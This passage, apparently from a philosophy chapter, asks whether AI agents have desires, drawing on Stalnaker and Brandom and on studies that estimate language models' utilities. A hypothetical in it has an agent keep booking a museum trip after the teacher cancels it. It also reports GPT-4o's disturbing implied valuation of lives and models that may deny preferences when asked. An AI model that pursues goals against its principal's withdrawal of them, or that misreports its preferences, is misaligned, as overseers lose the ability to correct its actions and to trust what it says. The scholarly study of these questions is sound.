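The dog presumably enjoys getting its ball, and some philosophers think desire depends on such feelings. Cappelen and Dever answer the objection that chatbots can't desire anything because they can't feel pleasure or displeasure. If the objection is right, a system without feelings would have no desires, however well it pursued its goals. But people want things they won't live to enjoy. A woman may leave money to a museum in her will because she wants the museum to survive her. A defender of the objection would have to say that the thought of the museum surviving pleases her now, but she might make the bequest without any such pleasure.

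Suppose a teacher asks an AI agent to book a museum visit for 30 pupils. The booking page rejects groups of more than 20, so the agent tries to book two smaller groups. The second slot is full, so it writes to the museum's education office. The agent changes its means as it learns more, as Stalnaker's definition of desire requires. A thermostat also works towards a goal, but it has only one means and keeps using it even when every window is open. It may not matter that the agent acts by writing. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a person who could act only through text should lack beliefs and desires. They add that some language models can also control machines, as when Google's PaLM-E directs a robot arm to pick up a bag of crisps.

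Goldstein and Levinstein worry that an AI agent's desires are "parasitic" on its instructions, since users set its goals. But a human travel agent also gets her goals from clients, and she still wants to book the trip she is working on. Their other worry, which they take from Raphaël Millière, is more serious. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence what an AI agent does, with no clear order of priority. If a slight change in the teacher's wording would have led the agent to give up at the first error message, it is misleading to say that it wanted to book the visit.

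Now suppose the teacher writes that the trip is off. One agent books the second group anyway. Another stops, cancels the first booking and offers to tell the education office. Only the second agent treats its goal as depending on the teacher's reason for it, as someone with a practical commitment should. Yet it would be odd to say that the first agent had no goal, since the teacher will complain about its persistence. Pursuing a goal flexibly is enough for a desire that helps us predict what a system will do, but an intention in Brandom's sense also requires the system to be answerable for its goal.

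### What models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences in 23 language models, the newest from 2024. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes.

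From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because models don't always give the same answer, the utility of an outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with a variance σ²(*x*). The formula for how often a model chooses *x* over *y* is:

Pr(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

The function Φ converts the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes about 84%. A model whose choices fit the formula well has something like a single scale of preference.

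The largest models' choices fitted the estimated utilities well. In fewer than 1% of sampled triples were these models' preferences circular, with *x* chosen over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny such a preference when asked directly.

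The estimated utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or changed the labels. The order of the two outcomes mattered more when a model had no clear favourite. In a sample of such pairs, GPT-4o often chose whichever outcome was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Averaging over both orders hides this pattern, because a model that always answers "A" will appear to choose each outcome half the time, just like a model that picks at random.

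Interpretationists attribute whatever beliefs and desires best predict a system's behaviour, so they treat a language model's consistent ranking of outcomes as evidence of preferences. But a consistent ranking may not express what the ranker wants. A wine critic who no longer drinks can still rank a hundred bottles consistently, and a language model might be ranking outcomes by how people usually judge them. To tell the difference, researchers have to check whether the ranking influences anything besides more rankings.

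### Choices that go round in a circle

In this invented example, a model's choices are inconsistent. A tester asks the model whether a museum should spend a grant on a free day for children (A), a bigger café (B) or a new roof (C). She offers each pair of options 100 times, in separate conversations, and varies the order. The model chooses A over B 80 times, B over C 75 times, and C over A 60 times.

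The model usually chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so no ranking of the three options matches all three results. The table shows how many of the 300 choices agree with each possible ranking.

| Ranking, best first | A and B | B and C | A and C | Total that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | 75 | 40 | 195 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 25 | 60 | 165 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 75 | 60 | 155 |
| A, C, B | 80 | 25 | 40 | 145 |
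| B, A, C | 20 | 75 | 40 | 135 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 25 | 60 | 105 |

Random variation around a fixed scale can't produce these majorities either. In Mazeika and colleagues' formula, one option is chosen over another more than half the time only if its average utility is higher. If A's average is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's, and A should be chosen over C most of the time.

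Treating each conversation as a separate agent with its own ranking doesn't help either. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the results "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if the tester assigns her questions to conversations at random, these results should turn up at most about 200 times in 300, but they turned up 215 times. The tester should still repeat the contest between A and C, because a model indifferent between them would choose C at least 60 times in about 3% of such tests.

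If the pattern holds up, an interpreter shouldn't attribute a single preference ranking to the model, because the best ranking predicts 65% of its choices and guessing would predict 50%. He could look for a desire that explains the circular preferences. Perhaps the model favours the roof over the children's day because it wants children to be safe, and a leaking roof matters less to it when the alternative is a café. He could test this by telling the model that the roof is ugly but sound.

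A scorekeeper would deal with one conversation at a time. Suppose she asks about all three pairs in the same conversation, and the model answers each independently with the same odds as before. In 62% of such conversations its answers will form a consistent ranking, and she will have no objection. In the other 38% they will form a circle, so whichever option the model recommends, one of its answers will have ranked another option higher. She can ask it to explain. If it answers that the roof matters more once children are coming, she can accept this and hold it to what follows from that. If it withdraws one of its choices, its record for that conversation will be consistent, even if other conversations continue to produce circles. If it does neither, she will record three preferences that it isn't entitled to act on together.

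### Offering models what they prefer

People's preferences usually affect their effort as well as their choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first estimated each model's utilities for a set of outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality or among animals of a given species. The estimates correctly predicted 94% of the choices that had not been used to make them.

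Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The instructions said that each piece was a competition entry and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Pieces written for preferred outcomes also did no better than pieces written with nothing on offer.

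The models could have written better. Their pieces won 76.8% of comparisons when Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to work hard, and 61.2% when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". The models also wrote worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries whose prompts named no outcome.

On Stalnaker's definition, this is evidence against the desires that the rankings seemed to reveal. A model that wanted the sponsor to save those lives, and believed that a better essay would help, should have written a better essay. Perhaps the models didn't believe the sponsor existed. The harmful prizes count against this explanation, since they appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect the models' writing. But they don't refute it, because training to avoid harmful requests could have this effect whether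 or not a model believes the story. It would also help to know how people behave in the same test, since a professional translator may do equally careful work for a charity she loves and one she barely cares about.

Preferences may still guide what models recommend. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A scorekeeper could treat the original choices as avowals, as she would treat a person's statement that he cares about a charity. If he knows that a better essay would raise money for the charity but makes no extra effort, she can ask him why. She can ask a model the same question, even if its avowal didn't help her predict what it would write.

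Forced choices also fail to show which of Brandom's three patterns lies behind an answer. A clerk who hates neckties but has to wear one to work will choose one every morning, and anyone estimating his utilities from those choices would conclude that he likes them. In the version of the chapter for *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom says that treating rational choice theory as a complete theory of reasons rests on a mistaken philosophy of logic. Whether or not he is right about that, a single utility scale doesn't distinguish between what someone wants, what his job requires and what he thinks nobody should do.

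A tester can separate these by changing the system's job. Suppose the museum's chatbot always recommends its own museum over a rival, and the tester tells it that it now works for the rival. If it immediately starts recommending the rival, it was following a requirement of its role, like the clerk with his necktie. If it keeps steering visitors to the first museum, and finds new ways to do so when she blocks the old ones, she has evidence of a preference. If it refuses under either employer to give out a visitor's home address, whatever the user says he wants, its refusal fits the pattern of the gossip example.
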